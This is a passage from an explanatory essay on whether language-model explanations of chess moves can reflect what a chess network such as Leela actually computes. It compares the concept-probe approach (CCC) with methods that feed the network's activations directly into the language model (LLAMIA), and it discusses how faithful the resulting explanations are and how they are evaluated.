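# Can a language model's explanation of a chess position be grounded in what a chess network computes?

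## How a chess network picks a move, and what grounding an explanation in it would mean

A chess network is a neural network that takes a chess position as input and returns a probability for every legal move and an estimate of how the game will end. The main open example is the network in Leela Chess Zero ("Leela"), an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Leela's network chooses strong moves but produces no language. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce fluent commentary on any position, including positions they have misread. Several research groups have used language models to explain moves chosen by a chess network or chess engine. It is still unclear whether these explanations contain any information about how the network chose the move, or only appear to.

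### One pass through the network

Leela's current networks are transformers, like language models, but they process the 64 squares of the board instead of a row of words. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes the input of one recent version, BT4. Each square gets a list of 112 numbers, which encode the pieces in the current position and the seven before it, castling rights, whose turn it is and a few other facts. The network then updates these lists in fifteen successive layers of arithmetic. Within each layer, an operation called attention mixes information between squares, so the list for the black king's square can depend on a white rook on the far side of the board.

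Two output stages read the final lists. The policy head combines each starting square with each destination square into one score per move, drops the illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities. If three legal moves have scores of 2, 1 and 0, exponentiating them and dividing by the total gives 67, 24 and 9 percent. The value head averages the lists over the whole board and returns the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. The Lc0 project's *Alphazero Primer* gives the simplest way to combine these into one number, Q = W − L, where W and L are the probabilities of a win and a loss. A 50 percent chance of winning and a 20 percent chance of losing give a Q of +0.3.

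No step in this pass tries out a move to see what happens, so any look-ahead has to be part of the arithmetic. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports signs of such look-ahead.

A chess network can play well from a single pass. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested a Leela network with 191 million parameters and no search. When the network always played the policy's top move, it reached a rating of 2374 Elo and solved 93.5 percent of 10,000 puzzles. When it instead tried each legal move and picked the one with the best resulting value, it reached 2466 Elo and solved 97.2 percent, which took one pass per legal move. On the paper's scale, weak players are rated roughly 500 Elo and the strongest humans about 3000.

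### What search adds

A full engine wraps the network in a search. Each round of Leela's search walks down a growing tree of possible continuations, evaluates one new position with the network and carries the value back up the path. At every branching it follows the move with the highest

Q + c · P · √N_total / (1 + N)

where Q is the average value of the positions examined after that move, P the policy's probability for it, N the number of visits it has had, N_total the visits to the position before it, and c a constant that sets how widely to explore.

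With c = 1 and 100 visits so far, suppose move A has a policy probability of 0.6, 79 visits and an average value of 0.10. Its score is 0.10 + 0.6 × 10/80 = 0.175. Move B has a probability of 0.2, 19 visits and an average value of 0.30, so its score is 0.30 + 0.2 × 10/20 = 0.40, and it gets the next visit. If B's average stays about the same, B eventually has more visits than A. The engine plays the most-visited move, so it then plays B even though the policy ranked A higher.

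The policy is itself a product of such searches. Leela's developers train it to reproduce the share of visits each move received during self-play games, and they train the value head on the results of those games. One pass is a quick guess at where a long search would end up. (Interpretability researchers tend to write "Leela" for the network alone; in tournaments the name means the engine with its search.)

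Stockfish, which won its 19th Top Chess Engine Championship title in 2026 (Chessdom, *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*), divides the work between network and search differently from Leela. Its light network only assigns a value to a position, and a specialised tree search called alpha-beta finds the move (Stockfish, *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*). Leela's large network also proposes moves to guide the search (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024, *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*). Stockfish 18 can search over 500 million positions per second on the highest-end hardware, according to its 2026 release announcement. An older comparison, cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine*, put Stockfish at 50 million positions per second and Leela at 40,000.

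So the reasons for a Stockfish move are spread across an enormous search tree, and examining its network would show only how it valued one position at a time. When Leela's network picks a move without search, the reasons lie in a single forward pass, which makes that network the natural one to examine. According to the announcement of Stockfish 19 (2026), the developers rescored all of Stockfish's training positions with a strong Leela network, so a Stockfish evaluation is a less independent check on Leela than it looks.

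### Reading and changing the numbers inside

A network's activations are the numbers it computes between input and output, and they come with no labels saying what they represent. For one position, BT4 has 1,024 activations for each of the 64 squares after each of its 15 layers, nearly a million in total.

To look for a concept such as king safety in a network's activations, researchers collect positions already labeled for that concept. The labels often come from an old version of Stockfish. Before Stockfish adopted a neural network, it scored positions with a formula that experts had written by hand out of chess concepts. (The developers removed the formula in August 2023, according to Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases* page, but old versions still run.) The researchers then train a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the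 results. The weights form the concept vector, a direction in the space of activations. A position's concept score is how far it lies along that direction.

Suppose a network had two activations, and a probe for "king in danger" learned the weights 0.8 and −0.6, with a positive score meaning danger and a negative score meaning safety. A position with activations (3, 1) scores 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, so the probe classifies the king as in danger. A position with activations (1, 2) scores −0.4, so it classifies the king as safe. The probe can be right about both positions even if the network never uses this information. Finding out whether the network uses it requires an intervention, in which someone changes the activations and observes the effect on the output.

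Subtracting 1.8 times the concept vector from (3, 1) leaves (1.56, 2.08) and reduces the danger score to zero. If the later layers take the score of an attacking move from the first activation alone, that score falls from 3 to 1.56, so the network uses the concept to score the move. But if they compute the score as 0.6 times the first activation plus 0.8 times the second, it stays at 2.6, so this network doesn't use the concept to score the move, even though the probe reads it equally well in both networks.

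Another weakness of probes is that they can learn the answer themselves from any rich enough set of numbers. A standard control is to train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights. Jenner and colleagues did this with a probe that predicts the destination of the move two turns ahead, and it reached 92 percent accuracy on the trained network and 15 percent on the random one. They also used a form of intervention called activation patching, which involves running the network on a slightly altered board and copying some of the resulting activations into its run on the original board.

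### Four things "grounded" can mean

In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with the pawn from the neighbouring h-file. The capture opens the h-file, so White's rook can move from d4 to h4 and give checkmate. No other first move wins. Calling a comment on this position "grounded" could mean any of four things.

The weakest claim is that the comment is true of the position. Anyone with a board and the rules can check that "a black pawn can capture a knight on g6" is true, and *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) uses software tools for such checks. But the comment does not usefully agree with the engine, because a beginner who read it would keep the knight well away from g6.

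The explanation "Knight to g6 wins: the pawn has to take, and the rook mates on h4" agrees with the engine's move and evaluation, but it need not draw on a network's activations. A decent club player could have written it without a computer. Software can also produce commentary using a network's outputs but not its activations. In *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines*, Lee, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned Leela's suggested move and winning probabilities into labels and had a language model write commentary to fit them.

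Suppose a program computes concept scores from the activations, finds that the danger to Black's king rises after the knight move, and prints "Knight to g6 exposes the black king." This comment is true, supports the engine's move, and comes from the activations, but it may still leave out what caused the choice. Perhaps the network is like the second toy network above, and cancelling the king-danger direction would not change the probability of the knight move.

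A comment that names the cause of the network's choice has to pass that kind of test. "The network ranks the knight move first because of what it has computed about h4" is a candidate, because Jenner and colleagues patched activations square by square in this position and found that changes on h4 in the middle layers had a strong effect on the output. It is also much less helpful to someone learning chess. And a correct claim about the cause does not imply that all the other claims are true. When a network blunders, an accurate account of what caused its choice will conflict with the engine's evaluation, and may have to mention a threat that does not exist.

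### Plausible and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) explain the standard terms in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's decision. Their example of an explanation that is plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful comes from a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations. A language model commenting on chess is much like this generator. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to conflate the two properties. A judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of why a program expects a defendant to reoffend may be worse off than one who reads none.

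Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's warnings apply directly to chess. The first is that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because if they understood the model that well, they would not need the explanation. Strong players who rate comments are therefore judging how plausible the comments are, along with anything they can check on the board. The second is that an explanation can improve users' performance without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, even though the highlights would not show what the model had computed.

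*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) calls a description faithful if it preserves the engine's strategy, so that a player who reads it can select the intended move. That is a sensible thing to want from a teacher, but it is different from being faithful in the sense used above. Some tests ask someone to predict a model's decision from its explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg trace these tests back to the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. That assumption fits chess poorly, because Stockfish, the full Leela engine and Leela's network alone should all play the same move in the knight sacrifice position, but would choose it in three quite different ways.

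Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for asking how faithful a method is, and for which inputs, instead of treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies, so it will fail on some input. For example, a method of explaining chess moves could be reliable in sharp tactical positions but poor in quiet ones.

### Faithful to what?

An explanation also needs a target, the thing whose choice it explains. Chess has at least four candidates: the network alone, the engine with its search, the language model that writes the text, and the position itself.

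The engine, which uses search, can choose a different move from the network alone. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzle positions in which the correct move ranks first at some intermediate layer of a Leela network but not in the final policy. When they ran Leela's self-play search on these positions, the correct move received the most visits in 99.4 percent of them. A commentary on the winning sacrifice, based on the principal variation (the sequence of best moves for both sides that the engine expects), may explain the engine's move very well, but it can't explain the network's choice, because the network chose a different move. Even "the network's choice" is somewhat imprecise, because in 97.0 percent of these positions the network's own value head rated the outcome of the correct move above the outcome of the move its policy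 picked.

When a language model both chooses the move and explains it, as in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), the explanation has to be faithful to the language model itself. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, studied explanations of this sort and concluded that sounding plausible, matching the model's own move and being correct are three distinct properties. Leela's network isn't involved here, so even a perfectly faithful explanation would be no evidence about Leela.

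An explanation of the position answers a chess student's usual question of why the move is good. "The pawn has to take and then the rook mates" would be just as good an answer if no computer had ever looked at the board. It is easy to make the mistake of presenting such an answer as the engine's reasoning. A reader who believes it may then trust the commentator's account in less clear positions, where there is no forced mate to check it against.

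### Where the views divide

Researchers have taken three broad views of how to join a language model to a chess network. *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (Kim, Goh and colleagues, 2024) extracts concept vectors from the network and has the language model put the most relevant concepts into words. *Exploring Collaboration between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (S I, Singh and colleagues, 2026) argues that any summary in words loses too much, so the language model should receive the activations directly. The third view, close to that of Cui and colleagues, is that an explanation only needs to be good chess and help a player, and that people can check this without looking inside the network.

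Experiments can test much of what people disagree about. Does the network represent human chess concepts, and does it use them? What does it compute when it chooses a move? Does an explanation contain any information that can't be inferred from the board and the move alone? If someone changes the network's activations, does the explanation change to match?

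## The case for concept vectors: telling a language model what the network registers

The most developed attempt to put a chess network's concepts into words is Concept-guided Chess Commentary (CCC), which Kim and colleagues presented at the computational linguistics conference NAACL in April 2025. CCC starts from a position and a move already chosen. Linear probes on a Leela network estimate which human chess concepts the move affects most, and OpenAI's language model GPT-4o uses those concepts to write a comment.

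The idea is attractive because the two models have complementary strengths. GPT-4o can write about king safety the way people do, but it often misjudges whose king is in danger. Leela's network very likely registers the danger, but only in its activations, which are a long list of numbers. The concept "king safety" can link the two models, because a probe can look for it in those activations and a language model can explain it in words.

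CCC also requires little training and is easy to inspect. Its only new parts are a few linear classifiers. Leela and GPT-4o don't need retraining, so a developer can swap in a better language model the day it comes out. Readers can also see the list of concept scores that the language model receives. If a comment praises White's extra space and "space" was nowhere near the top of the list, the reason came from the language model rather than from the scores. When a language model works alone, readers can check its comments only against the board.

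The best argument for CCC may be that its ranked list of concepts helps a language model choose what to talk about. Hundreds of things are true of any position, and a good comment picks two or three. Current language models still have trouble with this, even when they are given the facts. *Hallucinations on the Board* gave GPT-5.4 a set of chess tools, including Stockfish, and the share of its checkable claims that were false fell from 22.0 to 9.2 percent. But its comments covered 44.0 percent of the points that human experts had made about the same moves with the tools, and 44.6 percent without them. Claude Opus 4.7 did improve on this measure, from 45.3 to 58.3 percent.

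### How a move becomes a comment

The labels for the probes come from Stockfish 8. Its hand-written formula adds up separate terms for concepts such as material, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns and space, so it can report a score for each concept as well as a total. Kim and colleagues used it to score 200,000 positions from Lichess, a free chess site. For each concept, they kept the top 5 percent and bottom 5 percent of positions by score, which gave them 10,000 clear examples of each kind, and left out the rest.

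They then ran the positions through T78, an older Leela network that uses convolutions instead of attention, and recorded the activations at layer 40. They trained a linear support vector machine, a type of linear probe, on these activations. This method fits the flat boundary that separates the high-scoring positions from the low-scoring ones with the widest margin on either side. The concept vector w is perpendicular to that boundary and points from the low-scoring side to the high-scoring side.

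A position's concept score s(x) is the dot product of w with its activations a(x), so a move that turns position x into position y changes the score by

s(y) − s(x) = w · (a(y) − a(x)).

CCC ranks the concepts by this change. If it ranked them by score alone, every comment would be about material once a player was a rook ahead, because that lead usually lasts.

GPT-4o then receives the position, the move, an engine's evaluation and the concepts in order of priority. The prompt also contains a list of which pieces attack which and worked examples.

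Kim and colleagues illustrate CCC with the move Qd3 (queen to d3). The worked example here uses the same move, but the position and numbers are invented. The queen lands in front of a white bishop on c2, so both pieces aim along a diagonal at the h7 pawn next to Black's castled king. White is also a pawn ahead. Suppose the network has only three activations, (2, 1, 0) before the move and (3, 0, 2) after it.

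| Concept | Concept vector | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger to Black's king | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 2.5 | +2.0 |
| White's space | (0.4, 0.1, 0) | 0.9 | 1.2 | +0.3 |
| White's mobility | (0.2, 0.6, 0.1) | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| White's material | (0.9, 0.9, 0) | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0 |

Material has the highest score, but the move doesn't change that score, so material drops to the bottom of the list. Danger to Black's king ranks first, and GPT-4o might write, "Queen to d3 puts pressure on Black's king by lining up with the bishop against h7." The words "pressure on Black's king" can be traced to the network's activations, but GPT-4o took the bishop and the h7 pawn from the list of attacks or worked them out from the position. So even when everything works, the network supplies only the theme of the comment, not the concrete reason.

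### What five players thought of the comments

Kim and colleagues asked five chess players to rate comments on 50 moves. Each move had five comments from different sources, so every player rated 250 comments. The players rated correctness on a three-point scale, which the researchers converted to a range from 0 to 1.

| Source of the comment | Correctness |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o with engine evaluations | 0.43 |
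| GPT-4o with engine evaluations and concepts (CCC) | 0.60 |
| Human commentator | 0.62 |
| GAC, a model from 2018 | 0.63 |

The jump from 0.43 to 0.60 is probably real, even though the sample is only fifty moves. If the average rating had a standard deviation of about 0.3 across moves, which is a guess, the standard error of the difference between two sources would be about 0.06, and the jump is nearly three times that. Under the same assumption, the last three rows are too close to rank.

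Oddly, though, a model from 2018 did as well as the human commentator. In *Learning to Generate Move-by-Move Commentary for Chess Games*, Jhamtani, Gangal and colleagues (2018) collected comments on 298,008 moves from 11,578 games on GameKnot, a chess forum, and trained the model, GAC, on part of them. GAC is a small recurrent network. Its inputs are features that ordinary chess software can compute: which piece moved and where, what it attacks and what attacks it, and Stockfish's score before and after the move.

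Jhamtani and colleagues sorted the forum comments into six categories. Direct descriptions of a move, such as "An attack on the queen", and rationales for it, such as "Trying to force a way to eliminate d5 and prevent Bb5", each made up about 31 percent of the comments. The researchers trained GAC on direct descriptions, verdicts on a move's quality and comparisons between moves. They left out rationales, remarks on the wider game and general chat because these varied too much for a model to learn. GAC's comments therefore mostly describe what a move does and rarely try to explain why anyone would play it, which gives them fewer chances to be wrong. CCC's correctness score of 0.60 is more impressive than GAC's 0.63 because CCC's comments try to explain the move.

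The players also recorded the kinds of errors in the comments. With CCC, errors about illegal moves and tactics became less common, but errors in evaluating the position did not. The figure for evaluation errors was 0.32 for GPT-4o alone, 0.30 with engine evaluations and 0.34 with concepts. This is surprising, since king safety, mobility and space are ingredients of an evaluation. If the concept scores accounted for most of the improvement, evaluation errors in particular should have fallen.

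These scores are all out of date. GPT-4o misread the board so often that almost any accurate hint would have helped it. In 2026, *Hallucinations on the Board* found that 10.0 percent of the checkable claims in Gemini 3.1 Pro's comments were false when it worked without tools. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* estimates Gemini 3.1 Pro's playing strength at 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol's at 2071, on a scale where the median grandmaster has about 2730. Concept hints might still help models like these choose what to say, but we can't tell from GPT-4o's scores.

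### An automatic judge that misses errors

Having players rate comments is slow and expensive, so Kim and colleagues also built an automatic judge, GCC-Eval. Earlier work on chess commentary had mostly relied on metrics such as BLEU, which count how many words and phrases a generated comment shares with a human one. BLEU gives a low score to a correct comment that makes a different point from the human's, or makes the same point in other words. GCC-Eval instead has a GPT model mark each comment from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Two concern the chess, namely relevance (whether the comment sticks to what matters about the move) and completeness (whether it covers the critical points). The other two concern the quality of the language. Because the GPT model is weak at chess, the prompt includes engine output and a human comment on the same move.

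This doesn't seem to be enough. *Hallucinations on the Board* describes a comment that scored 4.9 out of 5 on GCC-Eval even though two of its three main claims contained factual errors. To test whether this was an isolated case, the paper ran GCC-Eval on 1,948 comments by four language models, two of which were used both with and without tools. It also split each comment into small claims, which GPT-5.4 checked with chess software. In 451 of the comments, at least half of the checkable claims failed.

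GCC-Eval still gave a third of these bad comments 4 or more for relevance. Within each model, bad comments got high relevance marks about as often as comments overall. The rate was 96.9 percent for both groups with GPT-5.4 without tools, and 8.0 percent against 7.4 percent with the much weaker Qwen3-8B. GCC-Eval separates fluent models from clumsy ones, but not a model's correct comments from its incorrect ones.

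The software-assisted check is imperfect too, because human players often disagreed with it when it accepted a claim. But when it rejected one, they agreed 83 to 94 percent of the time, so most of those 451 comments are probably bad. GCC-Eval's marks therefore add little to the case for CCC's correctness, which depends on the five players.

### How well the probes read the network

Kim and colleagues' probes classified 91 percent of positions correctly on average. The least accurate probe was right 74 percent of the time and the most accurate 100 percent, while guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. This is decent evidence that the activations contain information about most of the concepts.

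The probes' accuracy is much weaker evidence that they are suited to CCC's purpose. The accuracy figures cover only the extremes, positions where the king is in terrible danger or hardly any. Most positions in a game are in the 90 percent that the labels leave out, and a typical move shifts a concept only slightly.

A probe can be much less accurate on ordinary positions than on extreme ones. For a rough calculation, suppose that Stockfish's score for a concept and the probe's reading both follow a bell curve and are imperfectly correlated. A probe that classifies 91 percent of the extreme positions correctly would then have a correlation of about 0.56 with Stockfish's score, and it would correctly judge whether an ordinary position was above or below average for that concept about 69 percent of the time. The 74 percent probe would be right about 60 percent of the time. Detecting the change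 that one move makes is harder still. The real distributions surely aren't this tidy, and the probes could be better than this in the middle of the range, but nobody can tell from the published accuracy.

Accuracy also depends on where the positions come from. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) tested how well several methods could recognise six strategic concepts in a chess model. Recognition dropped by 10 to 20 percent on positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting position so that memorised openings are useless. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) point to a similar problem outside chess, where using different sets of examples for the same concept has led researchers to inconsistent conclusions.

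### What a change in concept score measures

Even with perfect probes, the ranking would partly reflect how the support vector machine happened to scale each vector, because a dot product has no natural unit. If typical scores for "space" range from −10 to 10 and those for "king safety" from −1 to 1, a trivial gain in space can outrank a severe loss of king safety. Dividing each score by its usual spread would fix this.

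The change of turn causes another problem. Leela's input always shows the board from the side of the player to move, so a White move switches the view from White's side to Black's. A probe may work well enough from both sides to sort extreme positions and still give scores that are, say, 0.5 higher whenever Black is to move. Every White move would then add 0.5 to the measured change in that concept, and every Black move would subtract 0.5. The offset would differ between concepts, so some would rank too high on the list. It would be cleaner to compare the position after the played move with the positions after other legal moves, since the same player is to move in all of them. This would also come closer to explaining why the move is better than the others, which is what a chess student wants to know.

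When Leela's network picks a move without search, it makes one pass, on the position before the move. CCC gets half of its information from a second pass, on the position after the move, so the change in concept score describes how the network represents the two positions, not what it computed when it ranked the moves. In many cases the network wouldn't have chosen the move at all, because CCC comments on whatever move it receives, including human mistakes. A CCC comment is therefore about the position. The method could support the claim that the network registers more danger to Black's king after a move, but not the claim that the network plays the move because of that danger.

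### What else was in the prompt

Kim and colleagues separately tested the effect of a single hint. On problems involving mate in one, where a player can give checkmate immediately, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 56.4 to 98.2 percent when the prompt contained a hint, according to the paper's table. (The main text gives 57 and 95 percent.) GPT-4o clearly makes good use of a correct hint, but the researchers wrote this one themselves instead of reading it from Leela, so the test isn't evidence about the network. Since a hint can change accuracy this much, it is important to know exactly what each version of GPT-4o had in its prompt in the main experiment.

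CCC's prompt includes the concepts, the list of attacks and the worked examples. The paper describes the baselines only as "unmodified" GPT-4o and GPT-4o with engine evaluations. If the baselines had neither the attacks nor the examples, the rise in correctness from 0.43 to 0.60 is the combined effect of all three additions, and we can't tell how much of it came from the concepts.

The pattern of errors suggests that the list of attacks helped a lot. Knowing which pieces attack which should prevent claims about impossible captures and nonexistent threats, and those are roughly the errors that became rarer. It should do little for judgments about who stands better, and those didn't improve. Other experiments support this. When Jhamtani and colleagues added features about attacks to GAC, its BLEU score on direct move descriptions rose from 1.41 to 1.85, then fell to 1.64 when they also added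 Stockfish's scores. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, checks on legality and the board position largely removed basic errors about where pieces stand and how they can move.

The concepts may still have been useful. Telling GPT-4o that a move is about king safety might keep it from inventing a tactic on the other side of the board, which would also reduce the number of tactical errors. A fairly easy test would be to run the same prompt without the concepts, and again with randomly chosen ones.

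### The substitution objection

A more basic objection would stand even if the concepts explained the whole improvement. The probes learn to reproduce Stockfish 8's scores, which Stockfish 8 can compute from the board in a fraction of a second. CCC could skip Leela's activations, rank the concepts by how much Stockfish 8's own scores change, and send that list to GPT-4o. The comments would probably be much the same.

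They might even improve, because Stockfish 8 gives all its terms in the same unit, fractions of a pawn, and calculates them separately for White and Black. That would remove the problems with scale and with the change of turn, and the probes' performance on ordinary positions would no longer matter. Cui and colleagues made a comparable swap when they tested concept guidance with the keywords that came with each chess puzzle, though keywords alone brought little improvement.

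The objection gets stronger as the probes get better. A perfect probe would match Stockfish 8's ranking exactly, so the activations would add nothing to the text. A worse probe would give a different ranking, but differences caused by noise are no improvement. Activations can add something only where the network evaluates a position differently from Stockfish 8 and the probe detects this correctly. Kim and colleagues trained their probes to differ from Stockfish 8 as rarely as possible.

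Despite the objection, a concept vector can provide evidence about the network. When a comment that Black's king is in more danger comes from Stockfish 8, it states a fact about the position according to a formula. When the same comment comes from a good probe, there is some reason to think that Leela's network registers the danger too. This difference matters to someone who wants to understand the network, though not to a student who wants to understand the move. The gain is modest because CCC includes no interventions to show whether Leela uses the concepts it registers.

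### Two reasons to extract concepts anyway

Kim and colleagues recognise that one could get concepts without a network, but they give two reasons for extracting them from one. The first is that a network may have learned more about chess than people know, in which case a list of concepts that people wrote down decades ago would leave out the most interesting part.

They take this idea from Schut and colleagues, who looked for such knowledge in AlphaZero. In one of their examples, most players would continue an attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps its advantage. To find the concepts behind moves like this, Schut and colleagues searched for sparse vectors, with as few non-zero numbers as possible, that satisfied constraints drawn from AlphaZero's play, without using human labels.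 They kept a vector only if it contained information missing from human games and another program could learn from examples of it. Then they showed example positions to four top grandmasters, who afterwards got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in positions of the same kind.

This is good evidence that a network can contain teachable ideas that people have not yet named. It does little to support CCC as it stands, because a probe trained on Stockfish 8's king-safety score can't find an idea that isn't in Stockfish 8's formula. A version of CCC built on Schut and colleagues' vectors would escape the substitution objection, because no existing program could supply the scores. But the concepts would have no names to pass to the language model. Schut and colleagues say that communicating such concepts may require new language, so they taught them with positions instead of words. They also found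 the concepts using AlphaZero's tree search as well as its network, so the concepts don't reflect only what the network computes in one pass.

The other reason is that extracted concepts can expose a network's defects. The substitution objection does fail here, because Stockfish 8's scores can't show what Leela's network gets wrong. Suppose Stockfish 8 rates Black's king as badly exposed, but the probe of Leela's network indicates that it is safe. If the network failed to register the danger, that would explain a later blunder, and analyzing the board alone would not reveal it. Schut and colleagues mention research outside chess in which explanation methods helped find faults in trained agents, such as overfitting to the training data.

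But a disagreement like this has at least two other possible causes. The probe may have misclassified the activations, since the average probe in CCC gets 9 percent of even the extreme cases wrong. Or the network may be right and Stockfish 8 wrong, since a hand-written formula can count attackers near a king as a danger when none of them can do any harm. To distinguish these causes, one would need to check whether the network's moves and evaluations fit the probe's output, and ideally change the concept in the activations to see how the moves and evaluations change. Kim and colleagues give detecting defects as a reason for their approach, but their experiments measure the quality of comments.

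Those two aims also conflict. A comment that faithfully reported the defect would have to say something like "the network treats Black's king as safe here, and it's wrong." CCC's comments are about the position and don't mention the network. If the probe correctly detected the network's mistake, the comment would probably say that Black's king is safe, and the five players would have marked it as an error.

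## The case for direct access: feeding the network's activations into a language model

A system like CCC reduces a network's activations to a few concepts, such as "king safety" and "space". If most of what Leela computes about the position has no such name, the list of concepts leaves it out. The alternative is to feed the activations directly into the language model and let it learn what to extract from them.

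In principle, feeding the activations directly into a language model needn't lose any information. The language model could calculate any concept score itself, along with many other things that nobody has built a probe for. Whether it learns to do so depends on its training. The drawback is that nobody can read the unlabeled numbers that pass between the two models, whereas anyone can inspect CCC's list of concepts.

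### An engine trained to play and to comment

Zang, Yu and Wan (2019) made an early version of this argument in *Automated Chess Commentator Powered by Neural Chess Engine*. They thought that a text generator would do better with a neural network's continuous internal representation of the board than with the separate features that GAC received, and that a good commentator needs to know how to play. They trained a convolutional network on 36 million moves from games between players rated at least 2000, and on games it played against itself. They then fed its board representation directly into small recurrent text generators. For comments about plans, the network first played several moves ahead, and the generator also received the resulting positions.

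Online workers who played chess rated the comments on a five-point scale. On the three types of comment that GAC could also write, the new system scored 3.99 for accuracy against GAC's 3.32, and 3.46 for insight against 2.99. Zang and colleagues also tried a weaker version of their engine, which won one game and lost 44 in a 100-game match against the stronger one. Comments based on the stronger engine were rated slightly higher, at 3.74 against 3.62 for accuracy and 3.49 against 3.32 for insight. That fits the idea that an engine that plays better produces better comments, although fixed templates scored higher than both versions on accuracy, at 4.03.

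This design is flawed as a way to explain a chess network because Zang and colleagues kept adjusting the engine while they trained the text generators, so its activations came to serve both play and commentary. Suppose the network learned to store "this move develops a piece" because human commentators often write that. The comment would then match the activations even if the stored fact never affected a move. Two systems from 2026, LLAMIA and QUEEN, avoid this problem by leaving Leela's network unchanged and training only the components that take its activations as input.

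### How LLAMIA reads Leela

LLAMIA, which S I and colleagues presented in September 2026, connects BT4 to Qwen3, an open-weight language model. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The largest version of LLAMIA uses a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters, whose embeddings have 5,120 numbers each. The model can process any list of 5,120 numbers, even one that doesn't represent a token.

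When LLAMIA queries Leela about a position, Leela's network, BT4, makes one pass over it. A small connecting network converts the activations from layer 14 of 15 into 32 embeddings, which LLAMIA inserts into its text as tokens. The researchers chose layer 14 because Leela's moves were easiest to predict from it, and 32 tokens because 64 worked no better.

Even this method summarizes the activations to some extent. The connecting network takes 1,024 numbers as input, while BT4 has 1,024 for each of the 64 squares at that layer. The paper doesn't explain how it reduces these to 1,024. The simplest way would be to average over the squares, which would blur the information about what is happening on each square.

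In the first of two training stages, Qwen3 stays fixed and only the connecting network learns. It trains on about five million Lichess positions, with questions about the evaluation, the best line, the legal moves or the general character of the position. Training adjusts the 32 tokens until Qwen3 can answer correctly from them, and the main target is the move Leela's policy ranks first.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, which trains Qwen3 and the connecting network together. LLAMIA makes eight attempts at each task, and training makes the better ones more likely. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If eight comments average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10, a comment that scores 0.75 has an advantage of +1.5, so training makes similar comments more likely. For puzzle difficulty, the score measures how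 close the estimate is to the puzzle's actual rating. For commentary, it comes mainly from GPT-4o, which compares the comment with Leela's best lines and a human commentary.

Unlike CCC, LLAMIA can also play a trial move on its board, receive new tokens for the resulting position and take the move back. S I and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 500 episodes of each task by strategy, and it found that LLAMIA compared positions this way in 40 percent of the commentary episodes.

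### The verbalization debt

To measure what the tokens add, S I and colleagues trained a twin of LLAMIA with the same Qwen3 model, data, rewards and tools. The twin receives Leela's output only as text. They call the gap in performance between the two the "verbalization debt". These are the results for the largest models:

| Task | Measure | Text only | Text and tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commentary on whole games | GPT-4o's mark, from 0 to 1 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
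| Puzzle interest | Rank correlation | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Puzzle difficulty | Rank correlation | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Reasons for single moves | Overlap with human comments (BLEU-2) | 33.2 | 45.8 |
| Predicting amateurs' moves | Share correct | 45% | 53% |

A rank correlation of 1 means the model put the puzzles in the right order, and 0 means its order was no better than random. "Interest" is how much Lichess users liked a puzzle, judging by their votes.

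The tokens do seem to help a lot with commentary, although GPT-4o both rewarded the comments in training and scored them in the test, so a model could raise its score by learning which comments GPT-4o rates highly. But versions of the two models without reinforcement learning already scored 0.58 and 0.32, so most of the gap was there before either could learn this. LLAMIA's commentary also shared more of its wording with the human commentary, with a BLEU-2 score of 58.0 against 33.2.

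### What the text-only twin was told

It's less clear that the use of words is the problem. The twin's messages from Leela contained the top moves with their probabilities and values, the chances of a win, draw and loss, and the principal variations, in about 150 tokens per request. They contained no concept scores or statements like "Black's king is in danger" or "this pawn has no defender". S I and colleagues cite CCC, but they didn't train a twin that received concepts as CCC does. They measured the debt for one rather limited verbalization, so their result can't settle whether a more detailed one would also fall short, which is what a supporter of concept vectors would want to know.

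They argue that puzzle interest depends on the full policy and on how the values of candidate moves compare, and that text can't convey these faithfully. But these are numbers, which can be written in a table. Many positions have thirty or forty legal moves, and listing the probability and value of each would take a few hundred tokens. A language model might make poor use of such a table, but the limitation would then be in how well the model reads tables, which a bigger model or more training might improve.

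Their results suggest that the twin didn't use all the information in the text. GPT-5.1, which also received Leela's output only as text and had no training on the task, got 0.55 for commentary, while the twin got 0.40. But GPT-5.1 got only 0.10 on puzzle interest, so the puzzle interest results are the best evidence that the tokens carry something the usual engine output lacks.

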